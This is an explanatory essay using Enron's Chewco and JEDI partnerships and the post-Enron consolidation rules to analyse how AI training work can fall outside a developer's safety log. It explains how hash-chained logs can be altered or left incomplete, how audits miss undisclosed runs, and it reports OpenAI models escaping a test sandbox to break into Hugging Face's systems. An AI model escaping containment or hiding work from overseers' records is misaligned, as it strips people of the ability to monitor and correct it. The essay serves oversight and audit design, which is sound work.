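# Enron's Off-Balance-Sheet Entities as a Precedent for AI Development Outside a Developer's Records

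## What company accounts and AI safety logs leave out

Enron, an energy company based in Houston, Texas, filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001, less than a month after announcing that its accounts since 1997 were wrong. The errors concerned partnerships that Enron's own finance staff managed. Enron had treated them as independent businesses and left their debts out of its accounts, although it carried much of the risk if they failed. Standard-setters later rewrote the rules, so a company deciding what to report must now consider its power over an entity and its exposure to the entity's losses, as well as ownership.

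Researchers and lawmakers want developers of the most capable AI models to document how they train, test and release those models. Some of that work is done in other firms' data centres or by other firms' employees. A company's reporting perimeter is the set of entities and activities that its accounts or safety records must cover. Readers of a record may not learn about work outside the perimeter, even if everything in the record is true.

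### Assets, debt and consolidated accounts

A balance sheet lists what a company owns (its assets), what it owes (here, its debt) and what would remain for the owners after it paid that debt (its equity). A company with $100 million of assets and $60 million of debt has $40 million of equity, so its debt-to-equity ratio is 1.5. If it borrows another $50 million to build a power plant, its assets rise to $150 million, its debt rises to $110 million, and the ratio rises to 2.75. Lenders watch this ratio because a company with little equity can absorb only small losses before it is unable to repay its debt.

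Most large companies are groups of many legal entities. Consolidation means reporting another entity's assets, debts and results as part of one's own. A 1959 American accounting standard included a presumption that consolidated accounts are more meaningful than separate ones whenever one company has a controlling financial interest in another. Without a rule like this, any company could make its balance sheet look stronger by moving its loans into a subsidiary.

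Now suppose a separate entity borrows the $50 million and owns the power plant. If the rules treat that entity as an outsider, the company's ratio stays at $1.50, and accountants call the new debt "off-balance-sheet". If the rules require the company to consolidate it, the ratio goes back to $2.75. The plant and the loan are the same either way. The company's real exposure depends on who loses money if the plant fails. Outside investors may bear the loss, but if the company has guaranteed the loan, it is about as exposed as if it had borrowed the money itself.

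A company can have sound reasons to use a special-purpose entity (SPE), which is a company, partnership or trust with one narrow task. Kavanagh (2003), in *The Uses and Abuses of Structured Finance*, gives the example of GMAC, the lending arm of General Motors. GMAC could borrow money to fund its car loans, or it could sell a pool of the loans to an SPE, which paid for them by selling securities to investors. The investors took on the risk that car buyers would default, but avoided the risks of steel prices and labour costs that came with General Motors shares. Kavanagh argues against tighter regulation because Enron's vehicles bore almost no resemblance to arrangements like this one. Her argument depends on the risk really moving to the investors, which often did not happen at Enron.

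Enron's motives are well documented. Three of its directors, Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), in *Report of Investigation*, examined the partnerships for the board. They describe a company moving quickly into new businesses that needed large sums at the start and earned little in the early years. More borrowing would have put pressure on Enron's credit rating, and its energy-trading business depended on keeping that rating at investment grade. Selling new shares had a different drawback, because it would have lowered earnings per share. (A company that earns $100 million on 100 million shares earns $1 a share; if it issues 25 million more and profit does not grow, the figure drops to 80 cents.)

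Enron brought outside investors into separate entities, which could borrow in their own names while Enron kept the rewards and the risks it believed it could manage. Powers and colleagues note that many of these arrangements still required a guarantee or other credit support from Enron. When Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001, it added $711 million of debt for 1997 and between $561 million and $685 million for each of the next three years.

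### What a developer's safety log would record

An AI developer's safety log would be the equivalent of an accountant's books. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes what one might contain. For each model, the log would identify the training data and its licences, the settings of the training run, and the test results the company relied on in deciding to release it. It would also record decisions and the names of those who made them, including who approved a large training run, who waived a requirement and why, and which version was released and on what terms. According to the paper, much of this information is currently kept in experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

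Such a log should also record how much computing each run used, so that outsiders can check the other entries against it, and how models are used inside the company. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, a period that a log beginning at release would have missed.

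### A log with three entries

A record is of little use if its keeper can secretly change it. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and in a hash chain, each entry's hash is calculated from both that entry and the previous entry's hash.

A toy version computes each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one (zero for the first entry) by 10, adding the number in the new entry, and taking the remainder after dividing by 97. The last column of the three-entry log below gives the fingerprints that result if somebody later changes the safety test score from 62 to 22.

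| Entry | Number recorded | Fingerprint stored | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training run, thousands of chip-hours | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2. Test for dangerous abilities, score | 62 | 74 | 34 |
| 3. Release approved, day of the month | 15 | 76 | 64 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain after the change gets 34 where the log holds 74, and knows that somebody has altered the second entry. If the forger replaces the 74 with 34, the third fingerprint no longer matches. Anybody could defeat this simple sum, so working systems use a far stronger function. *AuditWeave* (2026) describes a log for data and AI workflows that uses a function called SHA-256 and includes each entry's position in the calculation, so that swapping two entries also breaks the chain.

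A person who controls the entire log can still alter an entry and hide the change by recalculating every fingerprint from that entry onwards. They can also delete entries from the end, because the first two entries above still form a valid chain without the third. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening AI agents' work in biology, therefore calls for an outsider to hold the latest fingerprint and the number of entries. If an outsider has recorded "76, three entries" for the log above, comparing the log with that record will reveal either kind of tampering.

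Suppose the developer carried out a second training run, of 90,000 chip-hours, in another company's data centre and never entered it in the log. The fingerprints would still be 40, 74 and 76, and the outsider's copy would still match. There would be no gap in the numbering, because only entries are numbered.

### Integrity and completeness

The hash chain protects the integrity of the log, meaning that nobody has changed what is in it. A log can have integrity without being complete, which would require it to contain everything that should have been recorded. Financial auditors have long used separate tests for whether recorded events happened and whether all events were recorded.

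Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that sealing a log cannot establish that it is complete. A developer that made only the run in its log would have the same log as one that also made a run and left it out. An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, and "complete" would be false in the second, so an auditor who wants never to be wrong cannot give that verdict. Zhao writes about the actions of AI agents, programs that send emails or run code on a user's behalf, but the reasoning depends only on who writes the record and applies equally to a company's training runs. Proving that a log is incomplete is much easier, since one documented run that is missing from it is enough.

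In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the program that runs an AI agent and writes its record, then made the program write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified all 28 false records. According to Zhao, a second record that the researchers kept outside the program flagged all 28. Even without any tampering, SWE-agent, a widely used program, saved records that lacked some of the model's actions in 19 of 28 runs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal of its logging system.

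The second writer worked in that experiment because every message between agent and model passed through a point that the researchers could watch. A company's training runs pass through no such point, and the nearest substitute is its stock of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which a data-centre operator adds up the chip uses that it has declared and an inspector has checked, then compares the total with what the chips could have done. If a developer's chips can supply 100 million chip-hours in a year and verified uses come to 92 million, at most 8 million remain for anything undeclared. The measurement is rough because chips often repeat operations to save memory, so a run reported as 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5 times as many.

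A larger difficulty is that a correct total can still leave out work. If the same developer rents another 60 million chip-hours from a cloud company and the inspector counts only the chips the developer owns, the figures will still add up, but the inspector will miss the rented work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes accounting for the use of known data centres from establishing that there are no hidden ones. The paper is about states that cheat on treaties, but an auditor of a single company faces the same two tasks. Records can be complete only with respect to what they are supposed to cover. A perfect audit of Enron's own ledgers would not have put a partnership's loan on Enron's balance sheet if the rules placed that partnership outside it.

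Current audits of AI developers fall well short of this standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance and state that the lower two cannot detect undisclosed training runs. The third could detect major ones if compute accounting were adequate, but they thought this level might become feasible in early 2027 at the earliest. They also warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor finds a company's main product well controlled but misses a riskier model elsewhere, such as an internal research model or a custom version in a customer's data centre.

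### Four routes out of the log

Work can fall outside a developer's log by four main routes.

- **Subsidiaries:** a company that the developer owns may train or test models under its own name and keep its own records.
- **Cloud partners:** another firm may own the chips on which a model trains, or may run the finished model for its own customers.
- **Acquired teams:** researchers who arrive through a purchase, or through a deal to hire a start-up's staff and license its technology, may bring models whose early history no one at the developer logged.
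- **Contractors:** outside firms may produce training data or carry out tests with their own staff and on their own systems.

All four are ordinary business arrangements, as SPEs were for car lenders. Developers rent chips because data centres are expensive, and they hire contractors because some work needs thousands of people for a few months. Using a partner does not in itself suggest that a developer intends to hide anything.

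Evidence that a developer has used one of these routes to conceal work from a safety record is hard to find, and the research mostly describes what could happen. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains how a developer could split one large run among several cloud companies to stay below a legal threshold, but describes the likelihood of anyone trying this as uncertain. To close loopholes, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose counting several legal entities in formal partnership as one developer and including purchased and outsourced work in its total. They report no developer that has hidden a run through these loopholes. The closest reported case concerns the actions of a developer's partner. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which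 relays an investigation by The New Yorker, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI, and against OpenAI's advice. The scarcity of cases offers little reassurance, since a well-hidden run would leave few traces.

### Concealment and rules that never asked

Work can also be missing from a record because no rule required anyone to enter it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, during an internal test of their hacking ability, had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. California requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that this duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic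 harm, and that it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI published an account even though it did not have to report the incident to the state. The state's records would have been complete under the law even if OpenAI had published nothing. No subsidiary or partner was involved in this case. The law excluded the incident because of the kind of event it was, and a limit on the kinds of entity covered would have the same effect.

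Every rule has such limits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls the thresholds that decide whom a rule covers imperfect but necessary. An auditor can look for a run that a developer was required to log but left out, but if the developer was never required to log the run, only a change in the rule will help.

Powers and colleagues found that Enron designed some transactions to keep debt off its balance sheet within the rules, but then failed to follow those rules. One rule required an independent owner to invest an amount equal to at least 3% of an off-balance-sheet entity's assets and keep that money at risk. Enron had to correct its accounts because it broke the rules. But if an independent owner had really controlled such an entity and supplied the 3%, the entity could have borrowed the other 97%, and Enron could have left all that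 debt off its balance sheet without breaking the rule.

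## Chewco and JEDI: debt kept out by a partner that was not independent

The 3% rule grew out of leasing. An SPE would buy a building or a machine with borrowed money and lease it to a single company, which could use the asset without showing the debt on its own balance sheet. Banks were often willing to lend such an entity everything it needed. Ten days after Enron's bankruptcy, Robert Herdman, chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that the owner's 3% gave the SPE enough substance for accountants to treat it as separate from its sponsor. He said that only money from independent outsiders counted, correcting two congressmen who thought the 3% was the sponsor's own stake.

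Powers and colleagues describe the rule as an exception to the presumption that a sponsor consolidates its SPE. The exception had two conditions. The first was that the independent owner have at least 3% at risk, though the SEC's staff could expect more in a particular case. If payouts took the equity below the minimum, the owner had to put more in. Money protected by a guarantee or a promised return did not count toward the 3%.

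The second condition was that the independent owner control the SPE. Control had no percentage test, so accountants compared the investors' rights, often using guidance written for partnerships, and could reasonably disagree. According to Herdman's *Testimony Concerning Recent Events Relating to Enron Corporation* (2001), the controlling owner also had to hold the substantive risks and rewards of owning the SPE's assets.

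### CalPERS leaves the partnership

In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, formed an investment partnership called JEDI (Joint Energy Development Investment). Enron contributed $250 million of its own shares and CalPERS contributed $250 million in cash. Enron was the general partner, which ordinarily runs a partnership's business, but it shared control with CalPERS, so it reported its share of JEDI's gains and losses and left JEDI's debt off its balance sheet. CalPERS was independent of Enron and had a large amount of its own money at risk, and Enron's later corrections did not change its accounts for the years when CalPERS was the partner.

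In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS, its partner in JEDI, to join a new $1 billion partnership. Enron believed that CalPERS would not invest in both at once, so it agreed to buy out CalPERS's interest in JEDI for $383 million. Enron then needed a new partner, because without one it would have to consolidate JEDI.

Andrew Fastow, the head of Enron's finance group, proposed to manage and invest in Chewco, a new entity that would take CalPERS's place. Lawyers advised him that Enron would have to disclose his role to shareholders and that he would need approval from Kenneth Lay, the chairman and chief executive. Michael Kopper, an employee who reported to Fastow, took the role instead. Kopper was too junior for the disclosure requirement to apply, but Enron's code of conduct still required Lay's approval. Lay later said that he did not know Kopper and that nobody had asked him for approval. Jeffrey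 Skilling, then Enron's president, said he had approved Kopper's role himself, though the code did not give him that authority. Choosing Kopper avoided the disclosure but did not make Chewco any more independent of Fastow.

Enron's outside law firm, Vinson & Elkins, prepared Chewco's legal papers in about 48 hours in early November 1997. Chewco borrowed the entire purchase price. Chase Manhattan and Barclays each lent half, and Enron guaranteed all of it, according to the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Petitioner's Amended Complaint* in a later licensing case against seven accountants from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Chewco had no equity, and an Enron employee controlled it. Enron's staff on the deal knew that this did not meet the rule and planned to replace the loans before the end of the year.

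The executive committee of Enron's board considered the deal by telephone on November 5. Fastow told the members that Chewco had no affiliation with Enron. The diagram he presented of the permanent financing showed a $250 million bank loan that Enron would guarantee, a $132 million advance from JEDI and $11 million of equity "contributed by Chewco". That equity had to come from someone investing in Chewco, but neither the diagram nor the minutes identified who. The committee approved the guarantees. Kopper was on the call, but the minutes contain no mention of his personal part in the deal. Skilling believed he had discussed it with the board at some point, but none of the other directors the investigators interviewed remembered hearing of it.

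### Where the $11.5 million came from

Enron and Kopper looked for outside investors and found none. On December 30 they closed the permanent financing without any.

| Source of Chewco's capital | Amount | Where the money or backing came from |
|---|---|---|
| Bank loan | $240 million | Barclays, with a guarantee from Enron |
| Advance | $132 million | JEDI, which was helping to pay for a stake in itself |
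| Partners' equity | $11.5 million | $11.4 million from Barclays, about $0.1 million from Kopper and William Dodson |

Chewco was by this time a limited partnership, and Kopper ran its general partner. Its limited partner was Big River, a company owned by another company, Little River. Kopper had owned both until December 18, when he transferred them to Dodson. By 2002 it was common knowledge among Enron's finance staff that Kopper and Dodson were domestic partners, though Powers and colleagues could not say what anyone knew in 1997. Barclays advanced the $11.4 million to Big River and Little River, which invested it in Chewco.

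Barclays wanted to treat the advances as loans, while Enron needed to treat them as equity. The lawyers accommodated both by calling the documents "certificates" and "funding agreements" and the interest "yield". Powers and colleagues note that this was not unusual in SPE financing at the time, so the labels might have survived an auditor's review.

The arrangement failed because Barclays also wanted security. Under an early version, reserve accounts would have built up slowly from JEDI's future payouts, and Barclays could not have used them if that took the equity below 3%. But Barclays eventually insisted on $6.58 million in cash at closing, all of it pledged to repay the $11.4 million.

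According to the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy, the partners put in $11.49 million, exactly 3% of $383 million, so any reduction would take their contribution below 3%. Subtracting the cash collateral leaves $4.91 million at risk, or about 1.3%. Stricter ways of counting give even less.

| What counts as independent equity at risk | Amount | Share of $383 million |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the partners put in | $11.49 million | 3.00% |
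| The Barclays money only, without Kopper's and Dodson's | $11.36 million | 2.97% |
| Everything, minus the cash collateral | $4.91 million | 1.28% |
| The Barclays money only, minus the cash collateral | $4.78 million | 1.25% |
| Nothing, if the Barclays advances were really loans | $0 | 0.00% |

Kopper and Dodson's $125,000 did not stay at risk for long either. On January 8, 1998, nine days after they invested it, Chewco borrowed from JEDI and paid Kopper's company a management fee of $141,438. The Texas complaint contains allegations, not findings, but its account of the capital matches that of Powers and colleagues apart from rounding.

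Even real equity of 3% would have protected Enron very little. If Chewco's stake in JEDI had lost a fifth of its value, about $77 million, the partners would have absorbed only the first $11.5 million. JEDI and Barclays, as lenders, would have borne the other $65 million or so, and Enron had guaranteed Barclays's main loan.

### The letter of December 30

The cash for the reserve accounts came from JEDI, which had recently sold its interest in Coda Energy. Chewco's share of the proceeds was $16.6 million. In a letter dated December 30, 1997, Enron and Chewco agreed that Chewco could use $6.58 million of that share to fund the reserve accounts. Vinson & Elkins drafted the letter, and Kopper and an Enron officer signed it. JEDI wired the money to Barclays the same day.

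This letter and the reserve terms that Barclays had demanded formed a side agreement, a separate contract that changes who bears the risk shown in the main documents. A reader who saw only the partners' contributions would have found the required 3%, but the side agreement used JEDI's cash to protect more than half of it. The Los Angeles Times' *Enron Was Warned of Violations, Auditor Says* reports that Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, gave Congress a similar description. He said Enron had told its auditors about the bank's stake but had separately arranged cash collateral for half of it.

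A side agreement can defeat any test based on the terms of one contract. The 3% test measured money going into an entity, so an entity could appear to pass even if a second contract protected the investor from loss. An auditor can catch this only by finding the second contract. A rule that excused an AI developer from logging an independent partner's training runs would have the same weakness, because the main contract could give the partner control of the runs while a separate letter returned it to the developer.

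Enron and Chewco again left terms out of the main documents when Enron bought Chewco's stake in March 2001. Enron let Chewco delay repaying $15 million of its debt to JEDI until 2003. The two agreed to tie repayment to trust certificates that Chewco owned, but left these terms out of both the purchase agreement and the loan agreement. The purchase price also included $5.7 million for "breakage costs", which actually covered fees that JEDI still owed Enron. Powers and colleagues found some evidence that the people who chose this vague phrase thought it less likely to attract Andersen's attention.

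### Who controlled Chewco

Chewco may also have failed the control condition, but this is less certain. Accountants presume that a general partner controls a partnership, but the partnership agreement can limit the general partner's powers enough to overcome the presumption. Chewco's agreement placed modest limits on Kopper, which Powers and colleagues thought might have been enough. They also doubted that Kopper's control would have amounted to control by Enron, because he was not a senior officer there.

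The Texas board took the opposite view on both points. It also alleged that Enron controlled JEDI whatever Chewco's status. Under JEDI's revised agreement, Chewco had a say over new kinds of investment and a few technical matters. It could remove Enron as general partner only for serious misconduct or a material breach, and doing so would have dissolved JEDI. If the board was right, Enron should have consolidated JEDI even if an independent investor had put $11.49 million into Chewco.

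Dealings between Enron and Chewco support the board's view that Chewco was not independent in substance. When an Enron negotiator pressed Kopper for better terms, Fastow, who supervised both men, suggested that the negotiator was pushing too hard. An Enron employee did most of Chewco's paperwork on Enron's time, and Fastow's wife appears to have done some of it. Enron and Andersen did not need to decide in 2001 who controlled Chewco, because its equity shortfall was enough to disqualify it.

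### How JEDI followed Chewco into the accounts

Enron had kept JEDI out of its accounts on the ground that it shared control with an independent partner. JEDI's only other partner was Chewco, so once Enron had to consolidate Chewco, it could no longer claim to share control with an outsider. Enron therefore had to consolidate JEDI too, from November 1997 onwards.

| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction for Chewco and JEDI | Debt added for Chewco and JEDI |
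|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million | $711 million |
| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $153 million | $685 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $91 million | $628 million |

The debt figures are amounts outstanding in each year, so they should not be added together. They account for all the debt Enron added when it restated those four years. (A separate entity connected with LJM1, a partnership Fastow ran, reduced income further but added no debt.) Chewco owed Barclays only about $251 million at the end of 1997, so most of that year's $711 million was presumably JEDI's own borrowing. The reductions in income total $405 million, about 15% of what Enron had reported over the four years.

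Enron had been recording income from both entities. Chewco paid Enron a $10 million fee at closing for guaranteeing the Barclays loan, using cash from JEDI. Enron counted the whole fee as income in December 1997, although accounting rules generally required it to spread such a fee over the life of the guarantee. In March 1998 Enron and Chewco renamed most of JEDI's annual management fee a "required payment", and Enron immediately recorded $25.7 million of income for payments running to 2003. A group cannot earn money by charging itself fees, so consolidation cancels such income. Powers and colleagues thought that Enron probably could not have made some of these arrangements with an unrelated partner.

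JEDI also held 12 million Enron shares. Enron recorded part of the rise in their value as its own income, including $126 million in the first quarter of 2000, although companies generally may not count gains on their own shares as income. When the shares fell in early 2001, Enron did not record its part of the loss, which was $90 million.

### What Andersen knew

In late October 2001, after press reports about Chewco, Enron's board asked management to explain the partnership. Enron's accountants and lawyers searched the files, found the papers on the reserve accounts and took them to Andersen. Enron and Andersen concluded that Chewco had never qualified. Enron had already bought out Chewco's stake, so the error had lasted for Chewco's entire time as a partner in JEDI.

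Andersen billed Enron $80,000 for reviewing the transaction in 1997. At the U.S. House of Representatives hearing, Berardino testified that important information had apparently not reached his team, and that Andersen had notified Enron's audit committee of possible illegal acts. Andersen knew in 1997 that $11.4 million of Chewco's equity came from a large international bank, and accepted that this satisfied the 3% test, but Berardino said it did not know about the collateral.

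Powers and colleagues could neither confirm nor disprove this. The workpapers Andersen let them read show that the firm knew of JEDI's $16.6 million payment to Chewco, the source of the $6.58 million for Barclays, and had traced the cash to JEDI's records. The investigators did not know what the tracing involved, or whether it should have led Andersen to the reserve accounts. According to the Texas complaint, Andersen also audited JEDI from 1993 until at least 1999, so it was responsible for checking the books of the entity that had wired the money. It is hard to believe that Andersen could not have found out about the collateral, but this does not prove that anyone there saw the letter.

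The two sides also disagreed about why the investigators had learned so little. Powers and colleagues reported that Andersen had withheld some workpapers and refused to let them interview its staff. According to CNN/Money's *Berardino refutes Enron claim* (2002), Berardino replied that Enron had stopped trying to involve his firm. An Andersen spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron* called the findings self-serving and said the committee had rejected Andersen's attempts to provide information.

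### Who knew inside Enron

Many of the people who worked on the deal for Enron, including the officer who signed both the letter and the wire transfer authorisation, told the investigators that they did not remember the collateral. Others said that people had discussed it openly, and many documents from the time support them. Kopper certainly knew, because he signed the letter and every agreement with Barclays. Ben Glisan, who was responsible for the accounting, attended meetings that covered the reserve accounts. When Enron showed him the evidence in 2001, he apparently agreed that it ruled out any claim to have met the 3% test, but said he had not known of it at the time.

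Powers and colleagues could not tell whether Enron left Chewco without enough outside equity because of carelessness, bad judgement or employees putting their own interests first. Enron had a strong incentive to find a real investor, since $11.5 million of outside money might have kept more than $700 million of debt off its balance sheet. Kopper and Glisan declined to discuss the matter, and the committee had no power to compel them.

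Kopper's profits are at least consistent with self-interest. He and Dodson received about $10.5 million on their $125,000 investment, and Kopper's company collected another $1.6 million in management fees. Enron's treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, said he had proposed a return of $1 million when Enron was planning to buy Chewco out, and that Fastow had come back with $10 million. In September 2001 Enron paid Chewco a further $2.6 million for taxes, although Enron's own lawyer had advised that it owed nothing. An outsider who put up the whole $11.5 million would presumably have claimed most of the profit.

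Later investigators criticized Enron's leaders more strongly. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) drew on more than a million pages of subpoenaed documents and interviews with 13 directors. It found that the board had knowingly allowed billions of dollars of off-the-books activity. Neal Batson, the examiner in Enron's bankruptcy, concluded in his final report that Lay and Skilling had breached their duty to supervise several SPEs and had failed to respond to warning signs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Examiner Says Lay Is Liable*. These conclusions concern oversight of Enron's SPEs in general and do not establish that Lay, Skilling or the board knew about the $6.58 million in the reserve accounts.

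## The consolidation rules written after Enron: FIN 46, FIN 46(R) and FAS 167

Enron's restatement applied the 3% rule without changing it. In January 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting standards, replaced the rule with Interpretation No. 46, or FIN 46. Several large banks asked for more guidance on how to apply it, and in December FASB issued a revised version, FIN 46(R). The board split five to two on the revision, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Down the chimney comes FIN 46*, and the SEC had pressed the board to finish before the end of the year.

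Critics had objected while FASB was still drafting the rules. Satow (2002), in *Is the Financial Accounting Standards Board overreacting to Enron’s manipulation*, argued that some off-balance-sheet deals were respectable, citing a $750 billion market in which companies borrowed cheaply through vehicles run by banks. FASB agreed that many companies used such vehicles for good reasons. But its chairman told Forbes, as Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez recount in *Securitization without risk transfer* (2013), that a company with the risks and rewards of an operation ought to have it on its books. On this view, a bank with a vehicle's risks and rewards would have to report it even if the bank had a good reason for using it.

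### Variable interest entities

Companies had long consolidated entities in which they held a majority of the votes, and they still do for ordinary businesses. FIN 46 added a separate model for entities in which votes mean little. Henry Phillips, an accountant at Deloitte, called it an "alternative consolidation model" in projectfinance.law's *New Rules For Off-Balance-Sheet Financing*.

FASB reasoned that shareholders in an ordinary company lose money first if the business does badly, so they resist arrangements that raise their risk. If they have invested very little, another party stands to lose much more and is unlikely to let them make decisions against its interests. Contracts then determine who decides what, so a test based only on majority voting will identify the wrong party or none.

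FIN 46 bases its consolidation test on variable interests, which are stakes that gain or lose value as the entity does. Shares are variable interests. So is a guarantee of the entity's debts, because the guarantor must pay if the assets fall short. A manager's fee may also be one, depending on its terms.

An entity is a variable interest entity (VIE) if its design meets any one of three conditions. FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009) prints the wording of FIN 46(R) together with later changes, and in plain terms the conditions are these:

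- The equity at risk is too small to finance the entity's activities without further support from someone who will take losses ahead of the ordinary lenders.
- The owners as a group cannot make the important decisions, or have protection against the entity's losses, or have a cap on their profits.
- An investor has fewer votes than its share of the risks and rewards would suggest, and the entity works almost entirely for that investor.

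FIN 46 presumed that equity below 10% of an entity's assets was too small unless the company could show otherwise, and equity above 10% was not automatically enough. The old rule had let companies rely on a fixed percentage, but FIN 46 required them to compare the equity with the losses the entity might incur.

FASB also tightened the definition of equity at risk to exclude money that the entity, or anyone else involved with it, has given or lent to the owner. Barclays was also Chewco's main lender, so its $11.4 million would not have counted as equity at risk, even without the cash collateral. A company must also treat interests its employees hold as its own, which would have defeated the argument that Michael Kopper was too junior for his control of Chewco to matter.

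A company did not have to test an entity that was a genuine business. This exemption did not apply if the company had helped design the business or supplied more than half of its financial support, if nearly all of the business's activity was for the company, or if the business mainly carried out securitizations or leased property to a single tenant. For entities created before 2004, a company could also claim an exemption if it had made an "exhaustive effort" to get the necessary information and failed.

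### Finding the primary beneficiary

A VIE's primary beneficiary is the party that must consolidate it. Under FIN 46 and FIN 46(R), this was the party that would absorb most of the entity's expected losses, receive most of its expected residual returns, or both. If one party would absorb most of the losses and another would receive most of the returns, the party absorbing the losses had to consolidate the entity.

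"Expected losses" here means the sum of all possible shortfalls from the entity's average outcome, each weighted by its probability. Expected residual returns are the same sum for outcomes better than the average. An entity that will probably make a profit can therefore still have large expected losses.

Suppose a sponsor sets up an entity that buys assets for 100, using 3 of equity from outside owners and 97 of debt. The assets will be worth 60, 100 or 140, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Ignoring discounting, their average value is 0.25 × 60 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.25 × 140 = 100. Only the first outcome is below average, by 40, so expected losses are 0.25 × 40 = 10. Only the third is above average, also by 40, so expected residual returns are also 10.

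Equity of 3 is too thin, because there is one chance in four of losing 40. No lender would lend 97 on ordinary terms without protection, so the sponsor guarantees the debt, and the entity is a VIE. If the assets fall to 60, the outside owners lose 3 and the sponsor pays the other 37. The sponsor's share of expected losses is 0.25 × 37 = 9.25 out of 10, or 92.5%. The sponsor must therefore consolidate the entity, even if the outside owners would keep the entire gain in the good outcome.

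Suppose the sponsor finds an outsider to buy a note for 21. The note replaces part of the debt and absorbs losses once the equity is gone.

| Party | Loss if assets fall to 60, without the note | Share of expected losses | Loss if assets fall to 60, with the note | Share of expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside owners | 3 | 7.5% | 3 | 7.5% |
| Buyer of the note | – | – | 21 | 52.5% |
| Sponsor | 37 | 92.5% | 16 | 40% |

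The buyer of the note had more than half of the expected losses, so the buyer became the primary beneficiary. The test did not depend on who ran the entity, so the sponsor could take it off its balance sheet while still choosing the assets and arranging the borrowing. The sponsor could even collect most of the profits as fees, because losses took priority over returns under the test.

In this example the sponsor gives up a lot of risk. It would have to pay the outsider around 5, and probably more, to accept a one-in-four chance of losing 21. But banks soon found that they could get the same accounting result for much less.

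### How companies and banks responded

Many companies complied, and Ratcliffe observed in an article for accountants that many were adding significant assets and debts to their balance sheets. The Federal Reserve's *Special Notice* revised its figures for American commercial banks in December 2003 to reflect newly consolidated VIEs.

The banks had more at stake because of their commercial-paper conduits. A conduit is an SPE that buys loans, customers' unpaid bills and other assets, typically with three to five years to run. It funds these purchases by selling commercial paper, short-term debt that usually falls due within 30 days, and repays old paper by selling new paper. The sponsoring bank manages the conduit for fees and promises to provide cash if the new paper does not sell.

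In the autumn of 2003, CFO, a magazine for finance executives, described how consolidation would affect banks. Citigroup had about $55 billion in conduits. Banks generally had to hold capital equal to 8% of their assets, so consolidating that amount would have required about $4.4 billion in capital. Conduit assets also earned low margins, so consolidating them would have made a bank look less profitable. Wachovia consolidated $10 billion of them in July 2003 and estimated that its net interest margin for the year, a standard measure of what a bank earns on its lending, would drop by about 0.05 percentage points.

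Most banks looked for a way to restructure instead. Bank of America reportedly persuaded some of the companies that had sold assets to its conduits to take those assets back onto their own books, but few other companies were willing. A few banks considered merging their conduits into a joint venture. With three or more sponsors sharing the risk, none would bear a majority of the expected losses, so none would have to consolidate. But each bank would be exposed to its competitors' customers.

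The expected-loss note, a real version of the note for 21 in the example, was the method that caught on. HSBC, Citigroup, Mellon, Fleet and Royal Bank of Canada had all used it for at least some of their conduits by the time CFO went to press. GlobalCapital's *Expected Loss Notes Could Solve CDO Consolidation Puzzle* reported that structurers hoped to sell such notes to hedge funds, which had no regulatory capital requirements and so would be willing to consolidate a conduit for the right price.

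To sell a note that would absorb most of a conduit's expected losses, the bank had to know what those losses were. GlobalCapital's *Consolidation Of Special Purpose Entities* called the test "seemingly simple" but difficult to apply. Jonathan Widich, who ran Mellon's conduit, told CFO that it had never come close to a loss in 12 years. The obvious estimate was therefore zero, but the auditors would not accept that. His team took rating agencies' data, assumed that any asset the agencies downgraded would default, and simulated thousands of combinations of defaults and losses. The resulting estimate was in single-digit basis points (hundredths of a percent), or less than $1.2 million on $1.2 billion of assets.

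Other critics objected that the test could make managers consolidate entities in which they owned little or no equity. Asset Securitization Report's *Market weighs impact of FIN 46* pointed out that this could happen because the test counted management fees as part of the returns. But avoiding consolidation turned out to cost little. CFO estimated that if expected losses were 20 basis points and buyers of the note wanted a return of 25%, the note would add 5 basis points to a deal's cost, or $50,000 on $100 million. That undercut the prediction that FIN 46 would destroy the commercial-paper market. It also meant that a note for little more than $200,000 could keep $100 million off a bank's balance sheet.

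### How a tiny note could absorb most of the expected losses

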